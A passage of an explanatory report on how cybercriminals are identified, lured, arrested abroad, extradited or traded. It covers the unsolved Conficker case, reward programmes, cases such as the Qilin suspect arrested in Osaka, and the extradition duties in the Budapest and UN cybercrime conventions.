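The case against other alleged members has moved slowly. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Sergey Kamratov, et al* shows that one defendant, Dmytro Volokitin, first appeared in court in Seattle in September 2024, more than 13 years after the raids. The court then moved his trial from November 2024 to September 2025. The charges concern the sale of scareware, so a conviction would not establish who wrote Conficker.

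| People | Alleged or admitted role | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| People the SBU questioned or arrested in 2011 | Spreading scareware with Conficker, according to the SBU | Suspected; no known conviction |
| Dmytro Volokitin | Taking part in the scareware scheme | Charged; trial listed for September 2025 |
| Mikael Sallnert | Processing payments for the scheme | Convicted; four years in prison |
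| Alexander Mihailovski | Processing payments for the scheme | Convicted; four years in prison |
| Conficker's author or authors | Writing and releasing the worm | No public charge |

Ukrainian police arrested three Ukrainians in connection with Conficker in 2011, but Bowden found no record of a prosecution or conviction. No published document seems to connect the three with the defendants in Seattle. The SBU may have decided that it had the wrong people or too little evidence, or somebody may have stopped the case, as a former SBU officer says happened with Penchukov.

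### What Bowden reported in 2019

Bowden, who had written a book about the worm, wrote about it again in *The New York Times* in June 2019. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises his findings. Bowden had obtained an unclassified but little-read article from December 2015, published in a journal that the American government circulates to experts with security clearances. The article argued that Ukrainian criminals created Conficker as a platform for theft.

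Bowden concluded that the worm had spread so widely that it became "too hot to use". Thieves prefer not to attract attention, and security experts all over the world were watching this botnet of millions of computers. This would explain why its creators earned so little from it after so much effort. He contrasted this with the theories that academics had built it as an exercise or that a government had built it as a weapon. Some experts still disagreed with him.

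Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, who found the Ukrainian clues in 2009, also wrote the 2015 article, so its conclusion does not independently confirm their first suspicions. They may have had much better evidence by 2015, including some they could not publish earlier. Even so, tracing a worm to a group of criminals falls well short of proving in court which member wrote or released it.

### Microsoft's rewards

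On 12 February 2009, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible for Conficker, so a tip that only identified them would earn nothing. The Register's *MS puts up $250K bounty for Conficker author* described the offer as a revival of a programme that Microsoft had started in 2003 and barely used since 2004. The programme had paid out once, for the Sasser worm.

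| Worm | Reward offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | $250,000 from Microsoft | No one convicted of writing the original; an American teenager imprisoned for a modified version |
| Sobig, 2003 | $250,000 from Microsoft | No one convicted |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $250,000 from the software company SCO, and $250,000 from Microsoft for a second version | No one convicted |
| Sasser, 2004 | $250,000 from Microsoft | Paid to two informants; Sven Jaschan convicted in 2005 |
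| Conficker, 2009 | $250,000 from Microsoft | No one convicted |

The Sasser case is weaker evidence that advertised rewards work than the table suggests. Microsoft had not offered a reward for whoever wrote the worm when acquaintances of Jaschan, a German student, asked the company in May 2004 whether they would qualify for one. They knew about the programme from earlier offers. German police arrested Jaschan within days, he confessed, and a court gave him a suspended sentence because he had written the worm at 17. As far as anyone knows, no reward that Microsoft advertised for a particular worm has ever led to a conviction.

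The informants in the Sasser case knew the author personally, the police and courts in their country were willing to act, and nobody had to extradite him. The people who knew Conficker's authors, however, were probably other criminals, who could incriminate themselves by coming forward. They may also have doubted that a tip would lead to a conviction.

An informant's expected payment can be written as

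expected payment = reward × P(arrest and conviction, given the tip)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tip has a 90% chance of leading to a conviction in Germany. A reward of $250,000 is worth $225,000 to the informant. If the chance is only 2%, because the suspect lives somewhere that will neither extradite nor try him, the same reward is worth $5,000. Few people would betray a dangerous associate for that. The reward would have to be more than $11 million to offer about the same incentive as in the German case, even without counting the greater danger to the informant.

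The Register suggested that the reward might be useful even without an arrest, because fear of betrayal could make Conficker's authors hesitate to use the botnet. They used it very little, but this does not show that the reward worked, because they had another reason to give up. On the day it offered the reward, Microsoft also announced that it was working with researchers and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, to disable the addresses from which the worm sought instructions. This campaign may also have made the authors harder to identify, because criminals who abandon a botnet leave fewer payments and messages to trace.

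### American government rewards

The American government offers much larger rewards than Microsoft's for information about cybercriminals. In 2013 Congress allowed the State Department to pay for information about transnational organised crime, and its offers under that programme can reach $25 million. A separate programme, Rewards for Justice, offers up to $10 million for information about people who attack critical infrastructure on behalf of a foreign government.

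Most of the best-known offers concern Russians. The State Department offered $3 million for Bogachev in 2015, $5 million for Yakubets in 2019 and $10 million for Matveev in 2023. In May 2024 it offered $10 million for Dmitry Khoroshev, whom the United States accuses of running the LockBit ransomware programme. Rewards for Justice also offered up to $10 million in 2022 for information about six GRU officers. The department offered up to $10 million for the identity or location of Conti's leaders, whom it had not yet named, and a further $5 million for the arrest of anyone who conspired with the gang.

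These offers had different purposes. The reward for Conti's leaders was partly for identifying them, like Microsoft's. Khoroshev had promised $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, but investigators already knew it by the time the department offered a reward for him, on the day they named him. The department's reward could therefore help only with getting him into custody, for example by paying someone to report that he was about to travel.

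As of late 2026, the State Department appears not to have announced a payment for information about any cybercriminal living in Russia. It has paid in other cases, with more than $135 million paid by 2022 under the organised crime programme and an older one aimed at drug traffickers. It protects informants' identities and need not publicise payments, so it may have secretly paid for tips about hackers. But Bogachev, Yakubets and Khoroshev are still free, so any such tips have not led to their arrest. Russian prosecutors brought a case against Matveev in 2024, but there is no sign that an American reward contributed to it. German police have since identified Conti's alleged leader as Kovalev, and they have not said that a paid informant helped them.

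The people best placed to inform are also the hardest to reach with a reward. A Russian who sells information to the American government may face prosecution at home for treason or for secretly cooperating with a foreign state. American law bars officials, including foreign police officers, from collecting a reward for information they provide as part of their duties. A relative or business partner could still claim the money, but would have to leave Russia to spend it safely. If the offer required an arrest, the informant would also have to believe that the suspect was likely to travel to a country that would arrest him.

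Rewards may have effects that don't show up in arrest figures. A gang leader with a $10 million reward offered for his capture has to trust fewer people and may have to pay more for protection, but there is little public evidence of how large these effects are. LockBit continued to recruit affiliates after May 2024, but the effect of the reward is hard to isolate because police had seized the group's servers and exposed its internal records that February.

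### Identification, proof or custody?

A conviction for writing Conficker would have required investigators to identify a suspect, prove that person's role and take them into custody. The public record does not show which of these steps failed.

Investigators may have failed to identify who wrote Conficker. Nobody has published an author's name or collected Microsoft's reward. The clues from 2008 and 2009 pointed to a country and perhaps a city, but not to a person. However, the SBU said in 2011 that it and the FBI were investigating the same people, and by 2015 the SRI researchers thought they knew which group was responsible, so the authorities may well have had names they did not release.

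Investigators may have had names but lacked proof. American law punishes people for knowingly transmitting code that damages computers, not for writing it, so prosecutors would have had to show who released the worm. If different people wrote Conficker A and B, or if one person wrote the code and another held the key, prosecutors would also have had to prove who did what. Fraud was easier to prove because it left card payments, bank records and victims who could testify. Both men imprisoned by the Seattle court had processed payments, and both pleaded guilty.

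There is also some evidence that the obstacle was custody. Neither of the convicted men was Ukrainian, and police arrested both outside Ukraine. Since Ukraine cannot extradite its citizens, only a Ukrainian court could have tried a Ukrainian who wrote Conficker and stayed in the country. Ukrainian courts did not always hold cybercrime suspects for long. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine postures with cybercrime arrests but increased enforcement needed* describes a later case in which the authorities announced the arrest of suspected bank hackers and then released them on bail. But custody was the obstacle only if prosecutors had a suspect and enough evidence to charge him, and no public document shows that they had either.

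The American court documents in the scareware case were still sealed in June 2011, and there could also be a sealed indictment for Conficker itself. If there isn't, an American prosecution is probably no longer possible. The time limit for most federal crimes is five years, and a court can suspend it for up to three more while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. Even with the full extension, the limit for acts committed in 2008 and 2009 passed by 2017, unless the suspect had fled from justice. Microsoft's reward requires a conviction, so it may be impossible to earn in the United States.

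Conficker is a poor example of a foreign government sheltering criminals, though it is sometimes cited as one. The suspected host state was Ukraine, not Russia, and Ukraine gave investigators some help. It allowed the FBI to station an agent in Kyiv and raided 19 places in 2011, and the Justice Department credited the SBU with "critical assistance" when it announced both sentences. This help may not have extended to pursuing the worm's authors, because of corruption or a lack of evidence. The case shows that a large reward, a worldwide technical effort and several years of police cooperation can still fail to produce a publicly named suspect. Showing that a safe haven was the reason would require a named author, a case strong enough to charge him and a government that declined to act on it.

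## How are suspects caught after they leave a safe haven?

A safe haven protects a suspect only while he stays there. If he travels, the country he visits can arrest him at another state's request and extradite him, even if his own government never would. The two men whom the Seattle court imprisoned for the scareware fraud were outside their own countries when Danish and Austrian police arrested them. Many of the Russians whom American courts have tried for hacking were also arrested abroad.

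### From sealed charges to surrender

American prosecutors often ask a judge to seal the charges, which keeps them secret until an arrest. A suspect unaware of the charges has less reason to stay at home. Spain arrested Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian accused of using the Nefilim ransomware, in June 2024 and extradited him the following April. The court in Brooklyn unsealed the latest indictment only after he arrived, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge*.

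If every foreign trip carries the same chance of arrest, p, the chance of at least one arrest over n trips is

P(arrest) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p, the chance of arrest on each trip, is 5%. A hacker who takes two foreign holidays a year for ten years has a 64% chance of arrest. If prosecutors name him publicly and he takes only two trips in that decade, the chance falls to about 10%. This difference explains why prosecutors may keep a case secret for years, although the formula overstates the risk for someone who returns every year to the same friendly resort.

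An indictment filed within the time limit also allows a prosecution to go ahead when the arrest comes much later. In August 2026 Cyprus extradited Searzhudin Aktulayev, a Russian accused of sending malicious files to about 80,000 users of a freelancing website in 2016 and 2017, according to Notizie.it's *Cybercriminalità*.

Investigators then need to learn that the suspect is travelling. They may read about the trip in his messages, get passenger data from an airline, or wait for a border check to match his passport to an INTERPOL notice. Sometimes they seem to learn of the trip before the suspect is charged. An American court issued a warrant for Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh, two days before Italian police arrested him in July 2025, so prosecutors had probably learned where he was and then hurried to charge him.

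The next step is usually a provisional arrest, which lets police hold a suspect before the full extradition papers arrive. Treaties set a deadline for the requesting state to send them, often 40 or 60 days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer with Russian and Israeli nationality, on a U.S. provisional arrest request in August 2024, and he arrived in New Jersey the following March.

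A court then checks the suspect's identity, whether the alleged conduct is a crime in both countries (dual criminality), and whether extradition would put his human rights at risk. Appeals can make this the longest stage. Irish police arrested Oleksii Lytvynenko, the Conti suspect from Cork, in July 2023, and the Irish proceedings ended in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice.

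In many countries, a minister makes the final decision on extradition and can refuse it even if the judges have approved it. In Switzerland, a government office decides first, and the suspect can then appeal to the courts.

### The Qilin suspect in Osaka

In September 2024 the ransomware group Qilin attacked a logistics company in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and demanded $165,000 in bitcoin. State police began a covert investigation. The Insider reports that they got into the group's network and the computer of a man who called himself "snake", where they found that he was planning a holiday in Japan. German authorities have named him only as Vladimir K., a 28-year-old Russian. They say he worked mainly as a developer and received a substantial share of the ransoms.

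Clubic's *Traqué depuis des mois, un cadre présumé du ransomware Qilin arrêté* adds that investigators watched the group for months and traced its cryptocurrency, which helped them connect the nickname to a real person. The same operation therefore gave police both his identity and his destination. With only his name, they would have had to hope that a border check caught him.

Germany obtained a warrant for extortion against a suspected member of the Qilin hacker group and alerted Japan. A cybercrime unit of Japan's National Police Agency located him with help from the Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto police, according to Jiji Press' *Germany Arrests "Qilin" Hacker Group Member Extradited from Japan*. Officers detained him at an Osaka hotel on 26 May 2026, and Japan put him on a flight from Tokyo to Frankfurt on 2 October.

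Germany and Japan have no extradition treaty, but neither country's law requires one. Japan's extradition act allows surrender without a treaty if the requesting state promises to do the same for Japan. The Tokyo High Court reviews the request, and the justice minister then decides whether to hand the person over.

Japan might also have tried him itself, since Qilin's victims include the Japanese brewer Asahi. Cybernews' *Qilin hacker caught in Japan and handed over to Germany* notes that Japanese law bars the extradition of suspects who face prosecution in Japan, so Germany would have had to wait if Japanese prosecutors had charged him over an attack there. The prosecutors may have had no evidence linking him personally to attacks in Japan, because Qilin's affiliates carry them out.

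North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister called the arrest the biggest blow German investigators had struck against cybercrime, but Qilin continued to attack companies after May. The security company Check Point counted 279 Qilin victims in the second quarter of 2026, more than for any other ransomware group. The suspect was free for more than half of that quarter, so the figure is weak evidence of how much his absence hurt the gang. German authorities have identified three other leading members, who they believe are in Russia and who now have good reason to stay there.

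### Arrests in Thailand, Switzerland and Italy

Three other cases followed much the same sequence.

| Suspect | Citizenship | Arrested | Surrendered | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir K. | Russian | Osaka, May 2026 | To Germany, October 2026 | In custody before trial |
| Denis Obrezko | Russian | Phuket, November 2025 | To the United States, June 2026 | Pleaded not guilty |
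| Vyacheslav Penchukov | Ukrainian | Geneva, October 2022 | To the United States, 2023 | Serving nine years |
| Roman Khlynovskiy | Kazakh | Rimini, July 2025 | To the United States, November 2026 | Trial listed for January 2027 |

Obrezko is unusual because American prosecutors accuse him of spying for Russia, not of stealing for himself. According to an FBI affidavit described by RFE/RL, he worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017 and joined the Samara company Yutek in 2023. The FBI says Yutek's employees stole emails from European government agencies for the Russian state. Microsoft calls the hacking group Void Blizzard. Dutch intelligence calls it Laundry Bear and blames it for a 2024 hack of the Dutch police.

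Investigators traced emails to cryptocurrency payments, and traced one of those payments to an internet provider in Samara. The address used for the payments was linked to a Google account in Obrezko's name, which he had also used to register social media accounts. No single clue was decisive. After the arrest, Thai police took his laptop, phone and digital wallet from his hotel room, evidence that nobody could have seized in Samara. Notizie.it reports that the phone held summaries of more than 13,000 emails stolen from members of an Eastern European parliament.

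Many extradition treaties exclude political offences, and espionage is a standard example. The United States has charged Obrezko with conspiracy to commit computer fraud and unauthorised access to computers, which Thailand could treat as ordinary crimes. A Dutch analyst who had worked on the police break-in asked RFE/RL "what was he thinking going to Thailand?" and suggested that Obrezko might have overestimated the protection the Russian state gave him. That protection could not have stopped Thai police from arresting him, though it did bring Russian diplomats to his aid.

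Penchukov travelled even though his charges were public and American prosecutors had named him in 2014 as a leader of the gang behind the Zeus thefts. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, wrote that year that Penchukov had mentioned his newborn daughter's name and birth weight in a chat with associates, and that Ukrainian records contained only one match. Swiss police arrested Penchukov in Geneva on 23 October 2022 while he was on his way to meet his wife, Krebs on Security (2022) reports.

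At a hearing the next day he refused simplified extradition, which would have skipped the formal procedure. The Federal Office of Justice approved the American request on 15 November, 23 days after his arrest, though he could still appeal. He was a foreigner in Switzerland, so neither Ukraine's constitution nor his friends in Donetsk could help him. He pleaded guilty in the United States in February 2024 and was sentenced to nine years in prison that July. His arrest came more than twelve years after the failed Donetsk raids.

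Khlynovskiy's extradition took more than fifteen months. American prosecutors say he belonged to the 8-Digits Team, which worked with the INC and Lynx ransomware operations and claimed to hold more than 70 million health records. Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* lists charges including extortion and threats to publish intimate images. The group received far less than it demanded. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Il super-hacker Khlynovskiy “tenta” l’Italia* (2026) mentions two payments: $3 million from a software company and $5 million from a California hospital.

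While the case was before the Italian authorities, his wife asked Justice Minister Carlo Nordio to keep him in Italy. She and his lawyer argued that his knowledge could help the Italian state protect itself from hackers. The lawyer also said the defence was ready to challenge an extradition order in the administrative court. They were openly trying to make him useful to the country holding him, much as some hackers allegedly do in Russia. The attempt failed, and he appeared in court in Knoxville on 16 November 2026, according to Legal Reader's *Suspected Ransomware Group Member Extradited from Italy*. The court has set his trial for 19 January 2027, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.

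Accounts of the case do not include where he lived before his arrest, so he may not have left a safe haven. Ukrainian and Lithuanian investigators helped the FBI, which suggests he or his associates had links to those countries.

### Competing requests

When police abroad arrest a Russian hacker at the request of the United States, Russia often requests his extradition too. Uren (2023), in *Russia's Extradition Wars Are Not What You Think They Are*, cites five earlier examples going back to 2012. Russia's request may come with a criminal case that Russian prosecutors had not pursued before.

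Thailand arrested Obrezko in November 2025, and Russia put him on an international wanted list on 7 January 2026. Russia accused him of organising a criminal group and of computer-based theft, according to Gazeta.ru. Thailand chose to send him to the United States rather than Russia. The timing makes it look as if Russia opened the case to get him home, although investigators could have begun work on it before his arrest became public.

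Kazakhstan, by contrast, sent Nikita Kislitsin to Russia rather than the United States. Kazakh authorities detained Kislitsin, an executive at the Russian cybersecurity company FACCT, in June 2023 on an American warrant. The United States accused him of selling stolen data, including logins from the social media site Formspring. Russia then requested him on charges of hacking and extortion. Kazakhstan handed him to Russian officers on 21 December 2023, according to AKIpress' *Kazakhstan confirms extradition of hacker Kislitsyn to Russia* (2024).

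Uren thought Kislitsin's arrest might mean that fewer countries were willing to shelter cybercriminals, and he expected Russia to lose more of these extradition disputes. A case from earlier that year supported his view: Georgia had extradited to the United States a Russian accused of selling a password-guessing tool. Russia won the dispute over Kislitsin, but Georgia surrendered another Russian, Sergei Filimonov, in 2026. He is accused of running the technical side of a scheme that used fake bank websites to take $28 million from American accounts.

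No worldwide rule determines which request prevails when two states seek the same suspect's extradition. Article 17 of the European Convention on Extradition requires the state holding him to consider all the circumstances, especially the seriousness and place of the offences, the dates of the requests, the suspect's nationality, and whether one requesting state could later extradite him to the other. The last factor favours the United States over Russia, because the United States can try a Russian and then send him home, as it did with Yevgeny Nikulin, while Russia does not extradite its citizens. Kislitsin's return to Russia therefore probably ended any chance of an American trial.

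Kazakhstan isn't a party to that convention, and it had other reasons to prefer Russia. It belongs to regional extradition agreements with Russia but has no extradition treaty with the United States. Russia is also a powerful neighbour. Any of these could explain the decision, and Kazakhstan has not said which mattered most.

Nikulin's case shows how unequal the two sets of charges can be. Czech police arrested him in October 2016 over a huge theft of data from LinkedIn, and Russia then sought him for allegedly stealing about $3,450 online in 2009. Czech courts ruled that he could be extradited to either the United States or Russia, and the justice minister, who had the final choice, sent him to the United States. A US court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison in 2020.

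Gavin Wilde, an expert on Russian cyber operations at the Carnegie Endowment, told Uren that Russia mainly wants to appear equal to the United States and feels it must answer American indictments, which it sees as bullying through the courts. He also thought officials might fear what hackers know about links between criminals and the security services. The second motive fits a former FSB employee such as Obrezko better than someone accused of defrauding bank customers.

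### Exchanging prisoners

Convicted hackers can be freed early in prisoner exchanges. On 1 August 2024, Russia, the United States and several other countries carried out their largest prisoner exchange since the Cold War, and two of those who returned to Russia were hackers. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, was serving 27 years for credit card fraud that caused more than $169 million in losses. Vladislav Klyushin, a businessman with links to the Kremlin, was serving nine years for trading shares on information from stolen press releases. Swiss police had arrested him in March 2021.

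New Lines' *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker’s Arrest in the US* reports that 15 people left Russian prisons in return, including the reporter Evan Gershkovich and the former Marine Paul Whelan. Seleznev had spent about ten years in custody and Klyushin about three years and four months, each roughly 37% of his sentence. In February 2025 the United States also released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy, in exchange for the American teacher Marc Fogel.

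A prisoner exchange can also prevent a trial. French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025. American prosecutors accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that had attacked about 900 organisations. His lawyer said he was hopeless with computers and had bought a second-hand one. A French court approved his extradition, but under French law the government makes the final decision. In January 2026 France instead sent him to Russia in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher imprisoned there. No court has decided whether Kasatkin was guilty.

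Dzmitry Naskavets, a Belarusian who served an American sentence for fraud, told New Lines that the Kremlin's message to hackers is "we'll trade you back". Exchanges give hackers some grounds to believe this and may give Russia a reason to imprison more foreigners. But the promise is unreliable, since Seleznev waited a decade for an exchange and Nikulin served his American sentence without one. Russia is probably more interested in recovering a politician's son than an unknown affiliate.

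Governments also have a duty to their own citizens in foreign prisons, and few people would want Gershkovich to have stayed in prison so that two hackers could serve their full terms. But prisoner swaps weaken deterrence, which may lead to more cybercrime and more wrongful imprisonment.

### Which Aleksandr Ermakov?

On 28 June 2026, Armenian officers stopped a Russian tourist named Aleksandr Ermakov at Yerevan's airport. His wife says they showed him a photograph of himself from a social media page. The United States wanted an Aleksandr Ermakov for REvil ransomware attacks between April 2019 and July 2021, according to charging documents that Russian media say they have seen. His lawyers say he is the wrong Aleksandr Ermakov.

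They identify the tourist as Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov, a former prison-service lawyer from Omsk who does not speak English. They think the Americans want Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, the man sanctioned over the theft of records from the Australian insurer Medibank. The two names differ only in the patronymic, a middle name taken from the father's first name. The Hacker News points out that Australia's and Britain's sanctions lists include the patronymic, while the American list does not.

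The sanctioned man's Russian sentence supports the lawyers, because it still barred him from leaving Russia in July 2026. Unless he left illegally, he could not have been the tourist in Yerevan. But 1news.az reports that an unnamed law-enforcement source said the detainee's details fully matched those in the wanted notice, without saying which details. If they included both the name and the date of birth on the American sanctions list, 16 May 1990, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two to be different men.

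Both claims could be true if the Americans want the man from Omsk and the lawyers have assumed they mean the more famous Ermakov. The reported charges concern REvil, and the period they cover ends fifteen months before the Medibank theft. The United States has announced no charges against anyone of that name, so nobody outside the case can tell whether this explanation is right. Much of the defence's account comes through three Russian outlets that belong to the same media group.

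A passport and fingerprints might establish the detainee's identity, if the Americans have prints to compare. One of the lawyers said in July that the authorities had produced only a warrant. That month the detainee's brother expected his detention to be extended by up to 60 days, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026), and Armenia's justice ministry was considering the American request. Life.ru's *Россиянина экстрадировали из Грузии в США, где ему грозит 175 лет тюрьмы* still described the detainee's extradition as a possibility after Filimonov appeared in an American court in September. Armenia does not appear to have announced a decision since.

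### Lures

Investigators can try to lure out a suspect who stays in a safe haven. In November 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to Seattle for job interviews at Invita, a security company it had invented. They demonstrated their skills on computers that recorded what they typed, including their passwords. Agents used the passwords to copy evidence from servers in Russia, then obtained a warrant to examine it. American courts convicted both men. Russia's FSB responded by opening a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

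American law allows investigators to lure a suspect abroad by deception so that he can be arrested, but under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors are to consult the department's international office first. Some countries will not extradite a person whom investigators tricked into entering, and the country he left may regard the trick as a violation of its sovereignty. Luring the suspect straight to the United States avoids the first problem because no extradition is needed. One argument for lures is that the suspect chooses to travel and nobody uses force. But he makes that choice because of a lie, which lets the police capture someone they could not lawfully arrest in his own country.

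It can be hard to tell whether investigators used a lure. Ruslan Astamirov, a LockBit affiliate from Chechnya, travelled through Dubai, Barcelona and Mexico with three cousins in 2023 and asked for asylum at the American border in Arizona. The FBI was already interested in him. Astamirov told New Lines that he had wanted a house in Los Angeles, and prosecutors declined to say whether anyone had encouraged the journey. A former hacker interviewed by New Lines doubted that anyone had lured him, because he already had money and a job offer would not have tempted him. Astamirov pleaded guilty in July 2024.

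### Deportation instead of extradition

A government can also hand over a wanted foreigner without an extradition hearing, by deporting or expelling him. Seleznev's case is the best-known example in cybercrime. In July 2014, police in the Maldives stopped him at an airport at the end of his holiday and handed him to American agents, who flew him to Guam. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States, and Russia called the transfer a kidnapping.

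Seleznev asked an American judge to dismiss the case because of how he had been brought to the United States, but the judge refused. American courts have long held that an irregular arrest abroad does not normally prevent a trial. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Mexican case in which men working for American agents had abducted the defendant, a doctor. The Court reasoned that the extradition treaty did not expressly forbid abduction.

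European courts are stricter. In *Bozano v. France* (1986), French police drove an Italian man to Switzerland after French judges had refused to extradite him, and Switzerland then extradited him to Italy. The European Court of Human Rights held that his detention for the journey to Switzerland was unlawful because it was a disguised extradition meant to get around the judges' ruling. In *Bennett* (1993), Britain's highest court held that judges may stop a prosecution if the authorities deliberately ignored extradition procedures to bring the defendant to Britain.

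States are entitled to deport foreigners who break their immigration rules. Deportation avoids years of appeals and may be the only lawful route where no treaty exists. However, a suspect who is on a plane within hours has no chance to argue that the police have the wrong person. He also normally loses the protection of speciality, the rule that limits a trial to the crimes in the extradition request. Ermakov's lawyers have been able to contest his identity because Armenia is using a formal procedure.

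### Russia's complaint

Russian officials have accused the United States of "hunting" Russian citizens around the world. This is partly true, because agents do wait for particular people to travel. But Russia also pursues suspects in other countries. Indonesia arrested and extradited Alexander Zverev, the seller of personal data, at Russia's request, and Kazakhstan handed Kislitsin over to Russia. Russia's Criminal Code also applies to some foreigners who harm Russian interests from abroad, so Moscow does not object in principle to trying people for acts outside its territory.

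The complaint is stronger when it concerns how suspects reach court and what happens to them there. Seleznev had no extradition hearing, and his 27-year sentence was far longer than the maximum for cybercrime in Russia, which is seven to ten years according to New Lines. A Russian who robs Americans from Vladivostok can reasonably expect to be prosecuted in the United States, but his government can still object if agents fly him out before he has seen a local judge.

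Such arrests became less common after 2021, according to RFE/RL. One likely reason is that the war made travel to Europe harder for Russians. But the arrests have not stopped. Thailand, Georgia and Cyprus all extradited Russians to the United States in the summer of 2026.

### How many suspects are caught?

When the FBI announced Khlynovskiy's extradition in November 2026, its director, Kash Patel, said that the bureau had recorded 84 foreign transfers of custody and 157 extraditions over 21 months, increases of 71% and 121%. These figures cover all kinds of crime. RedState's *Five Years After Haiti's President Was Killed, 18 Suspects Face Charges* (2026) reports that in September Patel had counted 18 prisoners from Haiti, whom the FBI linked to the president's murder, as part of the same campaign. An article about border crime in The Center Square also reported his count of 23 extraditions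 in one month.

The totals also conflict. In September, Patel claimed more than 100 transfers of custody over 18 months, but in November he claimed only 84 over a longer period. *FBI extraditions soar as Patel ramps up foreign outreach, vows 'no sanctuary'* (Casiano, 2026) reported 157 extraditions at the start of September, a 65% increase. If the total was 157 on both dates, a 65% increase implies about 95 extraditions in the earlier period (157 ÷ 1.65), while a 121% increase implies about 71 (157 ÷ 2.21). The FBI may have changed its definitions or comparison periods, but the figures cannot show how much enforcement has increased.

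Cybercriminals probably account for a small share of fugitives returned to the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Secures Extradition of More Than a Dozen Fugitives* lists one month's arrivals from ten countries, including one Russian cybercriminal alongside people wanted for murder, drug trafficking and other crimes. The U.S. Marshals Service's *2026 Fugitive Apprehension* (2025) reports 966 international removals, including deportations and expulsions, apparently in a single year.

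Nobody seems to have published a count of how many charged cybercriminals are ever arrested, and outsiders can't make a complete one because some charges are sealed. The Justice Department's computer crime section has won more than 220 convictions since 2020, according to Legal Reader. But these include intellectual property cases, and there is no matching figure for defendants who remain free.

By December 2024, federal prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven alleged LockBit members, and police outside Russia had caught three of them: Astamirov, Panev and Mikhail Vasiliev, whom Canadian police arrested. That 43% comes from a small sample and overstates the chance of capture, because prosecutors may bring or reveal charges when they already have the suspect. A fourth, Mikhail Matveev, was arrested in Russia. New Lines reports that a court there gave him 18 months of restricted freedom,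 but other accounts of his case don't include this verdict.

Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that LockBit had almost 200 affiliates. Five of the seven defendants were affiliates, and only two of them, Astamirov and Vasiliev, had been caught outside Russia, or about 1% of all affiliates. The true arrest rate for active criminals is probably higher, because other countries have also made LockBit arrests and some affiliates may never have carried out a successful attack. Most of the people who used LockBit still had no public charges against them, and could travel abroad without knowing whether they faced arrest under a sealed warrant.

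## What can treaties, sanctions and server seizures do without the host state?

Arrests abroad do not reach suspects who stay in their home country. Governments have tried to bind the host state by treaty to prosecute anyone it will not extradite. They have also targeted the servers, payment services and business partners that cybercriminals need, many of which are in countries that cooperate.

### What the two conventions require

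The Budapest Convention has 82 member countries, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Article 24, reproduced in the online database Cyber Policy Portal, covers extradition for the convention's own offences, such as breaking into a computer or damaging data. It applies only if the maximum sentence for the act is at least one year in prison in both states. The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Its Article 37 also requires the act to be a crime in both states, but leaves any minimum penalty to domestic law and other treaties, according to the text published by the Council of the EU.

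Both articles make extradition subject to the requested state's own law, so neither obliges a state to surrender its citizens. Russia could join either convention without amending Article 61 of its constitution, but it would take on a duty to extradite or prosecute.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 24 | UN convention, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty arises | The state refuses solely because the suspect is its national, or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself | The state refuses solely because the suspect is its national |
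| Who must trigger it | The requesting state | The requesting state |
| What the refusing state must do | Submit the case to its prosecutors, who treat it like a comparable domestic offence | The same, "without undue delay" |
| What follows | It reports the final outcome | Both states cooperate on procedure and evidence |

This duty could matter in Russia, where police rarely open a hacking case without a local complaint. C's request might serve as that complaint, though prosecutors could still close the case.

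The word "solely" also lets A avoid the duty in the UN convention if it refuses partly because it considers the request political. The Budapest Convention is a little stricter. Its duty also covers a state that refuses because it claims jurisdiction, as Russia might with a foreigner who worked from Moscow. The Cyber Policy Portal text also includes an obligation to report the outcome, which makes it harder for A to ignore the case.

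The UN convention could help more with extraditing foreigners. A state that needs a treaty to extradite anyone may use the convention as that treaty. Azerbaijan has said it will, and Vietnam will do so with states that do the same, according to Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty.

### If a state ignores its duty

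C has few remedies if A does nothing. Under Article 45 of the Budapest Convention, the two states should negotiate. They can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. A government sheltering a hacker has no reason to agree.

Article 63 of the UN convention looks stronger. If negotiation fails, either state can demand arbitration, and if they cannot organise it within six months, either can go to the court. But a state can opt out when it joins, and Verdragenbank shows that all three countries that had ratified by September 2026 had opted out. Belgium was able to sue Senegal over Hissène Habré because the UN's torture convention has a similar clause and Senegal had not opted out.

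C could also suspend its own cooperation in response to a serious breach. That would hurt a state that often needs C's help, but it would have little effect on one that has already stopped cooperating.

Russia's record under an older treaty gives little reason for optimism. It ratified the European Convention on Extradition in 1999, and Article 6 already contains much the same duty. Governments seldom publish their requests under that article, so outsiders cannot count how many Russia has ignored. Still, the duty has led to no known Russian case against Vitalii Kovalev, the alleged leader of Conti and Trickbot.

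### Signatures, ratifications and Russia's position

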